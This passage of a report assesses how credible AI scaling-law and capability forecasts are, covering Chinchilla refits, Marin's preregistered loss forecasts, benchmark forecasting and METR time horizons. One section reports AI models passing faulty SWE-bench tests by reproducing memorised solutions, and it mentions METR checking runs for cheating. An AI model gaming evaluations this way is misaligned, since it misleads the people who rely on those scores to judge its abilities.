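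Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested this method for Open Athena on invented data, for which they knew the right answer. The method works perfectly if the exponents a and b are equal and the team has centred its trial sizes on the true best size. If the exponents differ, the true curve is lopsided and the parabola's lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true one. On noise-free data generated from DeepMind's published equation, the method recommended up to 5 percent too few tokens for a large run. With a more lopsided equation, the shortfall reached 23 percent. When the trial sizes were also off-centre, the method recommended nearly 35 percent too many tokens.

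Czech and colleagues also examined a real case, using data recovered from a figure in Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models. For a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, Approach 2 recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit of all five constants. They estimate that this would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Removing badly placed runs from the data eliminated nearly all of the difference. The estimate comes from comparing two fits, not from training a large AI model each way, and it assumes that the Chinchilla equation is correct.

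Their alternative makes the direct fit easier to solve by searching over only the two exponents instead of all five constants. Once the exponents are set, a program can calculate the other three constants exactly. This method recovered all five constants almost perfectly on noise-free data. Any team could run the same test on its own program in an afternoon.

### How much outsiders can check

Li and colleagues surveyed what 51 papers disclose about their fits. Of these, 45 give a numerical scaling law, 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 share their analysis code, and 17 provide scores or saved AI models. Most do not report any meaningful test of the law.

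The missing details can change the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues trained their own AI models, with up to 1 billion parameters, and refitted the equation under different choices. Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters changed the recommended ratio greatly. The ratio for large budgets was below 18 when they kept only runs with 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with 22 or more. A reader who sees only the final equation cannot tell whether the recommendation came from the AI models or from the choice of runs.

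The Chinchilla law eventually got something close to the independent reproduction that NASA requires for level 4 in technical review. It took two years, and outsiders had to recover the data by measuring coloured dots in a figure, but they found a serious mistake that DeepMind had missed. Several teams have refitted the law since. Li and colleagues and Czech and colleagues both used data recovered from DeepMind's figures, so they rechecked the fit but not the losses themselves. The new training runs by Porian and colleagues are stronger evidence because they produced new losses.

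Open suites make this kind of work much easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford measured new scores on Marin's public Delphi models at twelve compute budgets and published their code and data. Older work can be harder to revisit. Bryant and Liu refitted five published sets of training runs, but Kaplan's raw data are not public, so they used runs by Porian and colleagues as a stand-in. Outsiders usually have neither the runs nor the constants behind a company's internal forecast, so they cannot refit it.

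Publication does not guarantee a review, however. Sarma and colleagues discuss two influential models of when AI might match people at most economically valuable work in their RAND report. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, from 2020, estimates the compute needed by comparison with the human brain, and originally gave a median date of around 2050. Tom Davidson's model, from 2023, adds a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Sarma and colleagues found that neither has had "systematic independent replication or adversarial stress-testing". Critics have examined Cotra's central assumptions, but that does not reveal coding errors. It would also be valuable to check fully how the date depends on the inputs, since modest changes to the biological estimates can move the date by decades.

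### Grades for open and unpublished forecasts

The grades below use NASA's levels and apply to a loss forecast based on smaller runs of the same recipe. A forecast is open if its runs, AI models and code are public. Unpublished forecasts get the grades an outsider, such as a regulator, could justify. A grade of "2 or 3" means the evidence is clearly above level 1 and clearly below level 4, and the choice between 2 and 3 depends on the project.

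| Factor | Open | Unpublished | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual validation | Narrow pass | Fail, unless the company discloses a standard equation | The power law has plausible explanations for runs that read plentiful text once, but no agreed one. |
| Data pedigree | 2 or 3 | 0 | Outsiders can trace each loss to a run and measure it again. Level 4 requires data from the real system, which does not exist yet. |
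| Verification | 1 | 0 | Anyone can rerun the fit. A team that also tested its program on invented data, and published the result, could reach 2 or 3. |
| Technical review | 3 if outsiders have reproduced the fit; 1 if only colleagues have approved it | 0 | Level 4 also requires the reviewers to grade the evidence, and nobody appears to have done that. |
| Process management | 1 | 0 | Public code and dated forecasts are a record of the work, but they do not show that the team follows a defined process. |

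A forecast of benchmark scores from the same open suite would get the same grades, except that it would fail conceptual validation. The Chinchilla law's grades fall between those in the two columns. Its data pedigree is level 1 at best, because outsiders have only a figure and inconsistent parameter counts.

The company may have done good work despite a zero here, and its own assessor might justify much higher grades. But an outsider should not give credit for skill alone, because DeepMind's expert team got its fit wrong even with hundreds of training runs.

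The open grades are probably good enough for planning use, because a threefold error in tokens per parameter would have wasted little compute. For the inability use, a regulator could reject an unpublished forecast on these grades alone. The company could improve the grades without publishing its methods by letting independent reviewers rerun the fit in confidence, much as Anthropic gave METR access to private data for the November review. A favourable result would raise the technical review grade from 0 to 3.

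## Evidence from controlled training runs

Outsiders can refit a scaling law, but refitting doesn't show whether the law predicts a run that nobody has done yet. Testing that requires a team to train the large AI model and compare its loss with the forecast. In a well-controlled test, the team fits a curve to a series of small runs with increasing compute budgets, then records the loss it expects from the large run before training the large model with the same recipe.

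One recipe can use different settings for different runs. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, should usually be lower in longer runs. Marin therefore set it with a formula in the Delphi suite. Other things being equal, the formula roughly halves the learning rate when the number of tokens increases tenfold. Without such a rule, a team might tune its small runs well and its large run badly, and the curve would partly reflect that difference in tuning. Porian and colleagues found a problem of this kind in Kaplan's law.

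### Why the forecast should come first

A team that already knows the loss of the large run can produce a matching forecast in many ways. Suppose the team can use an equation with or without a floor, keep or drop the smallest runs, and choose among three fitting methods, which gives 12 possible forecasts. If these are spread evenly from 1.65 to 1.87, one of them will be within 0.01 of the true loss wherever it falls in that range, an error of about 0.6 percent. A team that had to pick one forecast in advance could miss by as much as 0.22. This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice is defensible and people tend to stop checking once the answer looks right.

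Preregistration, which means recording the forecast publicly before the result exists, removes this freedom. It also makes failures visible, whereas a team that made ten private forecasts and published only the best would look far more skilled than it was. According to Dial, Marin preregisters a forecast for each of its big runs and streams the training record live.

Researchers can also test a forecast on finished runs that they left out of the fit. This takes much less compute, and the fitting program can't adjust the equation's constants to match those runs. But the researchers may already know the results when they choose the equation, so a success of this kind deserves less weight than a preregistered one.

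### Forecasts of loss

The best-known early forecast was for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of AI models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any early results from the run, it predicted GPT-4's loss on some of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training text. In the graph it published, GPT-4 falls very close to the curve. But OpenAI kept the AI model's size, training data and compute secret, so nobody outside the company could repeat the fit.

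Marin's Delphi suite, released in May 2026, is a better test for outsiders because the AI models and the data behind the graphs are public. The small runs used 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest run used about 300 times the top of that range, and Marin's *About Delphi* lists it at just under 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens. The preregistered forecast was off by less than 0.2 percent. On a loss of 2.05, an error of 0.2 percent would be about 0.004, or just over 1 percent of the 0.35 improvement from the larger run in the first section's invented example.

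A test like this is informative only if a plausible rival forecast would have failed it. The two invented curves from the section on the ASME standard, one with a floor and one without, agreed closely over the small runs but were 0.18 apart at 300 times the compute. An error of 0.2 percent is small enough to tell them apart easily. They would be only 0.05 apart at 6.7 times the compute of the largest small run, so a short extrapolation is a much weaker test of the equation.

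Marin's next preregistered forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on each token. The model has 129 billion parameters and uses 16 billion at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252. Hall reports that the actual loss was within 1 percent of the forecast, and according to the summary published with Liang's post, Marin "beat" the forecast, so the loss was between about 2.23 and 2.252. A lower loss is better for the model's users, but in validation any difference between the predicted and actual loss counts as error.

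Marin's next large run, Snowball, also finished within 1 percent of its loss target. The model has 67 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. During training, the team changed the mix of text and lengthened the passages the model could process, so the result is a less clean test of one fixed recipe.

This difficulty is greater for the 535-billion-parameter run, which finished on 5 November 2026. About two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions". During the run, however, the team updated the mix of text, later moved to a second phase with another mix, and twice lengthened the passages, from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. To separate the benefit of these changes from an error in the curve, the team would also have needed a forecast of each change's effect.

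### Failures on the way to a good forecast

A scaling law assumes that training goes normally. In an earlier project, Marin learned that a training recipe can become less stable as the model grows. When the team scaled up its existing recipe from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the loss spiked much more often.

Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial and the team deliberately looked for faults that they had not thought of. They found at least three:

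- An error in a calculation shared between chips made the parameters of the output layer collapse. This happened about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run out of ten.
- One way of training the embeddings looked fine at first. But when the team raised their learning rate by a factor of 1.2, the largest spikes in the gradient, the correction calculated at each step, grew from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. At a factor of 1.4 they reached about 700 times.
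- Without a penalty that discourages extreme values in the output layer, the loss blew up in AI models that had read unusually many tokens for their size.

A short test run could easily finish before the first fault occurred, but the big run would take about 390,000 steps. The scaling law has no term for any of these faults, and a good fit to small runs would not have revealed them. The forecast therefore assumes a stable run, and NASA would require a team to report that assumption.

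Forecasts can also fail when the ladder is too short. The interactive page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* covers midtraining, a later stage of training on more specialised text. It fits a curve to the loss on mathematical text from Delphi runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, then compares the curve with runs of 10²¹ and 10²². As readers remove the largest of the small runs, the forecasts get worse until the fit collapses. The page also offers a curve without a floor and includes a warning that this curve predicts too low a loss at very large compute. These comparisons support using a long ladder and a floor, but they test the fit on finished runs that it left out, so they are not preregistered successes.

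Researchers are now trying to predict the whole course of a training run, not only its end. *Universal scaling law* (2026), from late November, presents curves that predict loss and evaluation metrics at any point in training and at any scale. A developer with a reliable curve could compare a large run with it every day and might notice a deviation early enough to act.

### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

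An accurate loss forecast does not guarantee an accurate score, because the S-shaped curve that converts one into the other can magnify a small error or add its own. One common choice is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(20 × (L − M)))

L is the loss, and M is the midpoint, the loss at which an AI model solves half the tasks. The slope of 20 is invented for this example. It makes the score rise from 12 to 88 percent as the loss falls by 0.2. If the predicted loss and the estimated midpoint are both 2.25, the forecast score is 50 percent. The table shows the true score if the developer has made one mistake.

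| Mistake | Size of the error | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss too high by 0.2 percent | 0.0045 | 52% |
| Predicted loss too high by 1 percent | 0.0225 | 61% |
| Midpoint set too low | 0.05 | 73% |

If the loss forecast's error is as small as Delphi's, the first step contributes only about 2 points. If the error is 1 percent, the first step contributes 11. The midpoint error contributes 23, and even a perfect loss forecast would not reduce it.

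Developers have good reason to worry about errors in the midpoint, especially if they take it from other developers' AI models, as Marin did. Two models with the same loss can have different scores if, for example, one was trained on more mathematics. Such an error is also hard to detect from low scores. With the midpoint error in the table, a small model expected to score 2 percent would score 5 percent. On a test of 100 tasks, that is a difference of three answers, which could easily be due to chance.

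### How marking can create a jump

Part of the difficulty comes from how answers are scored. In this invented example, each correct answer is ten tokens long, and an AI model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each token right | Score if each token earns a mark | Score if only a perfect answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
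| 60% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 34.9% |

The middle column rises steadily. The last column stays near zero for three rows and then rises sharply, although the AI model improved by the same amount from each row to the next. A forecaster who saw only the first three scores in that column might conclude that the model lacked the ability and would not gain it.

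Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that some apparent jumps in ability come from strict marking. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) also cites work by Du and others that links some jumps to particular levels of loss. Other researchers have found tasks where the jump remains after the metric is changed. Both explanations can be right for different tasks.

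A smoother metric gives the forecaster a trend to fit, but it does not change what the AI model can do. If a program works only when all ten tokens are correct, its user cares how often the model gets all ten right. The forecaster must still convert the smoother metric into that score, and the conversion can be wrong.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability before the model had finished training, using a subset of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. OpenAI took the logarithm of the share of attempts that solved each problem, averaged it over the problems, and extrapolated a power law fitted to models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100 is as big a step as going from 1 in 10 to success every time, so small models that rarely succeed can still contribute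 useful data. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method can't use a problem that the small models never solve. Krajewski and colleagues also note that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that the average error over many tasks falls predictably with loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the 46 tasks in that work separately, testing whether each score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, fit closely. On the other 28, the scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

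Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams both used, and the teams' results showed different patterns on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one set of results and followed a clean trend in the other. The teams' experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its AI models covered too narrow a range of loss.

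The text used to measure loss affected how training datasets compared. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, AI models trained on two different datasets followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. When they measured loss on computer code, one dataset appeared much better. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which dataset looked better. A score forecast based on loss therefore needs to specify the text used to measure loss as well as the benchmark.

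The 39 percent is the share of tasks that one kind of equation fits, not a success rate for forecasts. A task with a sudden rise counts as a failure even if an S-curve would describe it well, so the share of tasks that a developer could have predicted might be higher. It might also be lower, because an equation that closely fits existing results can still forecast poorly. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome the problems they found.

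Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, had more success by skipping the loss and fitting scores directly to compute. They trained AI models with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments, and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, their equation is:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 10 percent and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log(Q). After three successive tenfold increases, the scores are 32, 56 and 75 percent. The score follows an S-shaped curve, though the equation has only two constants.

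They fitted this equation to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the results of larger runs that they had left out of the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with errors of 0.5 points on SciQ, a test of science questions, and 5.6 points on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. They also found the direct method more accurate on their data than a two-step forecast, because errors in the two steps build up.

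The test was easier than forecasting a much larger AI model, for two reasons. The target runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, compared with 300 times for the forecast of Delphi's loss. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted only scores at least 5 points above guessing, so their method cannot be used until an AI model has begun to succeed at the task.

Krajewski and colleagues' results also give an example of how hindsight can reduce forecast error. They tried a second, more flexible equation, which had an average error of 2.5 points. Each equation was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. Choosing the better equation for each benchmark after seeing the results would lower the average error to 1.5 points. Nobody could have made that selection beforehand, and the researchers did not claim the lower figure.

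### Hints for AI models that score near zero

The newest method addresses the tasks on which small AI models almost always fail. Van Adrichem and colleagues give the AI model some help, measure how its score rises with the amount of help, and use the pattern to predict how a larger AI model will do with none. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in front of the AI model.
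- Masking provides the whole solution with some of its words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger AI model influence the choice of each token.

Delphi models score close to zero on GSM8K without hints until training compute reaches 10²² operations. When they are shown half the words of a solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scores above 7 percent. The researchers can therefore get useful scores from runs that use a thousandth of the compute.

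The researchers then fit one S-curve to all the scores. A score's position on the curve depends on the sum β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and the three βs are fitted constants. Help and compute can therefore substitute for each other. For example, if β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, half a unit of help would have the same effect as ten times the compute. To forecast the large AI model's score without hints, the researchers enter its compute and set H to zero.

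The largest Delphi model solves 25.9 percent of the GSM8K problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to predict this score to within 3 percentage points from runs of at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding runs of up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

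Further tests applied truncation and masking to families of AI models from other developers, with harder mathematics problems and expert-level questions. Across all families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary curve can fail badly when there is almost no information to fit. In one case, when fitted to only two AI models, it predicted a score near 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

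Forecasts made with hints also failed in some cases. On the Delphi models, truncation and masking used alone missed by large amounts in opposite directions when extrapolating beyond ten times the compute, though their average did well. Logit mixing gave poor forecasts for the other families when the helper came from the same family as the AI models under test. It also needed repeated training runs. The average error on the Delphi forecasts was 3.3 points with several runs at most compute budgets, each with a different random seed, compared with 10.2 points with only the original run at each budget.

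Van Adrichem and colleagues did most of those repeat training runs themselves, after the largest Delphi model had been trained. They left that model out of the fit, but they could have known its score while they developed the method. Their forecasts are strong evidence that forecasting can work even when scores are near zero, but weaker evidence of how well the method would work on a model that nobody has trained.

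### How favourable the comparisons are

The following table sorts the evidence by when the forecasters fixed their forecast.

| Timing | Loss | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded before the result | GPT-4; the largest Delphi run; Marin's run with 129 billion parameters | GPT-4 on coding problems |
| Tested on finished runs left out of the fit | Delphi midtraining | Krajewski and colleagues; van Adrichem and colleagues |
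| Fit to existing results only | None | Lourie and colleagues |

Marin also forecast the largest Delphi model's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but it describes only the loss forecast as preregistered. That leaves only one result on benchmark scores that was clearly forecast in advance, and it comes from a company whose fit outsiders cannot reproduce.

Marin's two preregistered forecasts of loss were accurate to within 1 percent, and the error for Delphi was small compared with the improvement a developer would expect from such a large run. Under the ASME standard, however, an assessor would probably put the rigour of the comparison at level (b) of the four in ASME's early slides, because Marin calculated the difference but published no uncertainty for either the forecast or the result. Marin has done only one run at Delphi's largest budget, so nobody knows how much the loss would vary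 if it trained the model again. A project therefore could not apply NASA's check for overlapping intervals and would have to set a maximum percentage error in advance.

On the number of test samples, using the version of that factor suggested earlier for scaling laws, the Delphi and mixture-of-experts recipes each meet level (a), because each has one preregistered result at the largest scale. Several successful forecasts would meet level (b), but these two results don't count together because the recipes differ.

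Under NASA's standard, a loss forecast for a new run could reach level 2 for validation if the assessor accepts the earlier large runs as representative of the new one. Whether they are representative is partly a matter of applicability, since the new run may be much larger. Level 3 requires measurements of the real system, so no forecast can reach it before training starts.

Benchmark forecasts stay at NASA's level 0 as long as they fail conceptual validation, even if they closely match the results, but a close match does count under the ASME standard. Forecasts match results fairly well on popular benchmarks when the AI models in the fit already score above guessing and the target model is only a few times larger. The match is mixed for single tasks in general. For tasks on which small AI models fail, the best results so far come from a method that researchers have tested only on AI models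 that had already been trained. They could improve on this fairly easily by publishing a forecast with hints before the next large public training run begins.

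## Evidence from trends across released models

Most controlled tests have used AI models from open projects such as Marin. The training recipes of the most capable models are secret, so outsiders have to forecast those models' capabilities by extending trends across released models.

An analyst can plot the scores against training compute, release date or a common ability factor, which is a single number that summarises an AI model's results on many tests. AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so one number captures most of the differences between them. But a future model's ability factor is unknown, so the analyst must first predict it from compute or date.

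This design covers the systems that people worry about. The scores come from finished products, with all their later training and often with software tools. However, the analyst can't control how the models are trained, and a trend over time combines growth in spending with progress in methods. If spending stopped growing, the trend would probably slow, and the analyst couldn't predict this from the release dates.

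Selection is another problem. Developers release the AI models that turned out well and keep some of their strongest ones for internal use. Analysts then often fit the trend line only to models that set records, and a record is partly luck. Suppose every model has a true score of 50 and chance moves each measured score by about 3 points. The expected record is 50 with one developer and almost 55 with ten, although no model has improved.

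### Six ways to draw the line

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for forecasting benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from compute or release date with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict an intermediate number with a straight line fitted to record-setting models, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to all the models. The intermediate number is either a common ability factor or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two AI models' answers they prefer.

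To test the methods, they sorted 38 AI models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for record-setting AI models, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks. (It is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

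| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common ability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects better training methods. But each group contained only a few record-setting models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the ranking is uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-ranked method, which goes from release date through Elo, because almost every leading model had an Elo rating, while most developers no longer disclosed compute.

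They then forecast results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. An AI model works on these problems inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. The scaffold matters a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. With low elicitation, meaning little effort to get the best out of the AI model, they predicted 54 or 55 percent, and with high elicitation 85 or 87 percent. (The paper gives both versions of each figure.)

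### How the SWE-bench forecast turned out

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on 23 February 2026 was 80.9 percent. The high-elicitation forecast was 4 to 6 points too high. This error is smaller than the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the earlier tests, even though the forecast was made almost a year ahead. However, the forecast overstated the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.2 percent by between a fifth and a third. The low-elicitation forecast is harder to check because it applies only to AI models in the simple scaffold.

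Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative, since their data mostly predated AI models that reason at length before answering. The forecast was instead too high, and faults in the benchmark may explain part of the error. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that were not in the problem description.

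An AI model that solved every valid problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, which is below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues let their S-curve rise to 100 percent, which is an error in the form of the equation. Earlier scores were too far below 84 percent to reveal it.

AI models can score above 84 percent because they can pass a faulty test if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce a solution or the exact wording of a problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected better programming, stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, and recommended another.

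This makes the close match less reassuring. If AI models had seen some of the benchmark's answers before producing the scores used both to fit and to check the forecast, the forecast could predict benchmark scores correctly but still be wrong about programming ability. NASA's handbook describes the same danger when a faulty sensor gives a wrong measurement that agrees with a wrong model.

Changes in testing can also shift the scores. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers 484 of the 500 problems and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If a trend line combines results from before and after the upgrade, any gains from the better scaffold will look like progress in AI models.

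### The best score that a budget can buy

Someone planning safeguards may care less about the average AI model than about the best one that people could build with a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated an upper boundary, the score that 98 percent of AI models stay at or below at each level of training compute. They used about 5,000 existing results on six benchmarks and produced more than 2,000 new ones with the same testing procedure.

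They divided the older results into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted an S-shaped boundary to one period, and checked it on the next. The coverage error was zero if 98 percent of the next period's AI models also fell at or below the boundary. The error stayed within 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. Three of these test reasoning or scientific knowledge, and the fourth, MMLU-Pro, is a harder version of MMLU.

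The boundary should leave 2 in 100 AI models above it, so an error of 2 points can double that number to 4. Accounting for compute reduced the average error across all six benchmarks by less than one might expect, from 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored compute to 2.2 points with the S-curve.

The boundary for mathematics kept moving. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score an AI model with 13 billion parameters could reach on hard mathematics problems rose from 3 percent at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. A developer who used the early mathematics boundary to argue that small AI models would stay weak at mathematics would have been badly wrong.

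Zhang and colleagues also checked the boundaries on AI models from outside the leaderboard, released up to March 2026, and found that the boundaries still held except in mathematics. This is good evidence that some relationships between compute and scores last for a year or so, but not much evidence about larger training runs, because in the tests from one period to the next they deliberately compared AI models only where the ranges of compute overlapped.

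### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 percent, so every trend in scores eventually flattens. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring ability in human working time. An AI model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on about half of the tasks, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The model usually works much faster than the person.

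METR calculates it in four steps:

1. People with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If nobody has succeeded or tried, researchers estimate the length.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times with software tools.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR scores every run as a pass or a fail.
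4. METR fits a curve relating the AI model's success rate to task length.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the AI model succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. METR plots the horizons of record-setting AI models against their release dates. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

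The horizon averages over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How good the measurements are

METR's results are the referent for a forecast of time horizons, so an assessor has to grade them as carefully as results from a laboratory test. Their main weakness is the small number of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of those.

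The task lengths are also rough estimates. METR (2026) found in a March analysis that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Because there are so few long tasks, reasonable changes to the method can substantially change an AI model's time horizon.

| Change | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
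|---|---|
| Move to the larger collection of tasks | GPT-5 rises from 138 to 214 minutes; one version of GPT-4 falls from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to about 7 |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent AI models fall by 10 to 15 percent |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |

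The horizon in the last row is lower even though the results are better. Failures on a few very easy tasks make an AI model's fitted curve shallower, so without them the curve is steeper and drops to 50 percent sooner.

The fall in the second row came almost entirely from a few tasks about optimising AI software, which Claude Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. It could also suggest that the model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not.

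METR also found an error in its own program. Until March 2026, the program penalised steep curves, which inadvertently raised the estimated horizons of strong AI models. Correcting the error lowered recent results by up to 20 percent. In engineering terms, this was a verification failure, like the early stop in the Chinchilla fit, and it affected the referent.

An error of a factor of 2 in individual time horizons has little effect on the trend, because the trend runs from seconds to hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The choice of tasks can matter more. With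 METR's larger task collection, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Steady growth in AI time horizons does not necessarily mean steady growth in ability, because equal steps along the trend may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

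One of the measure's creators listed its limitations in a January 2026 note for METR. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The test tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, unlike much real work, and developers can train AI models on any kind of task that a computer can grade. The researcher stands by the long-run trend but advises against reading much into a 10 or 20 percent gap between AI models.

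The difference from real work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from a general index of ability with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecast can therefore match METR's results and still be far off for work inside a company. The ratios are one commentator's calculations, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so they do not show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

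### When AI models outran the tasks

A horizon is easiest to estimate when an AI model succeeds on many tasks and fails on many others. Once it passes almost everything, there is little data to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Models reached that point in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

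METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described even the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated". In May METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

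METR also does not measure every AI model. It warns readers not to treat its chart as complete, and when it added the May notice it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A trend fitted to the published points can therefore miss a record high or date it too late.

### A forecast that lasted a month

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed that progress might have sped up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

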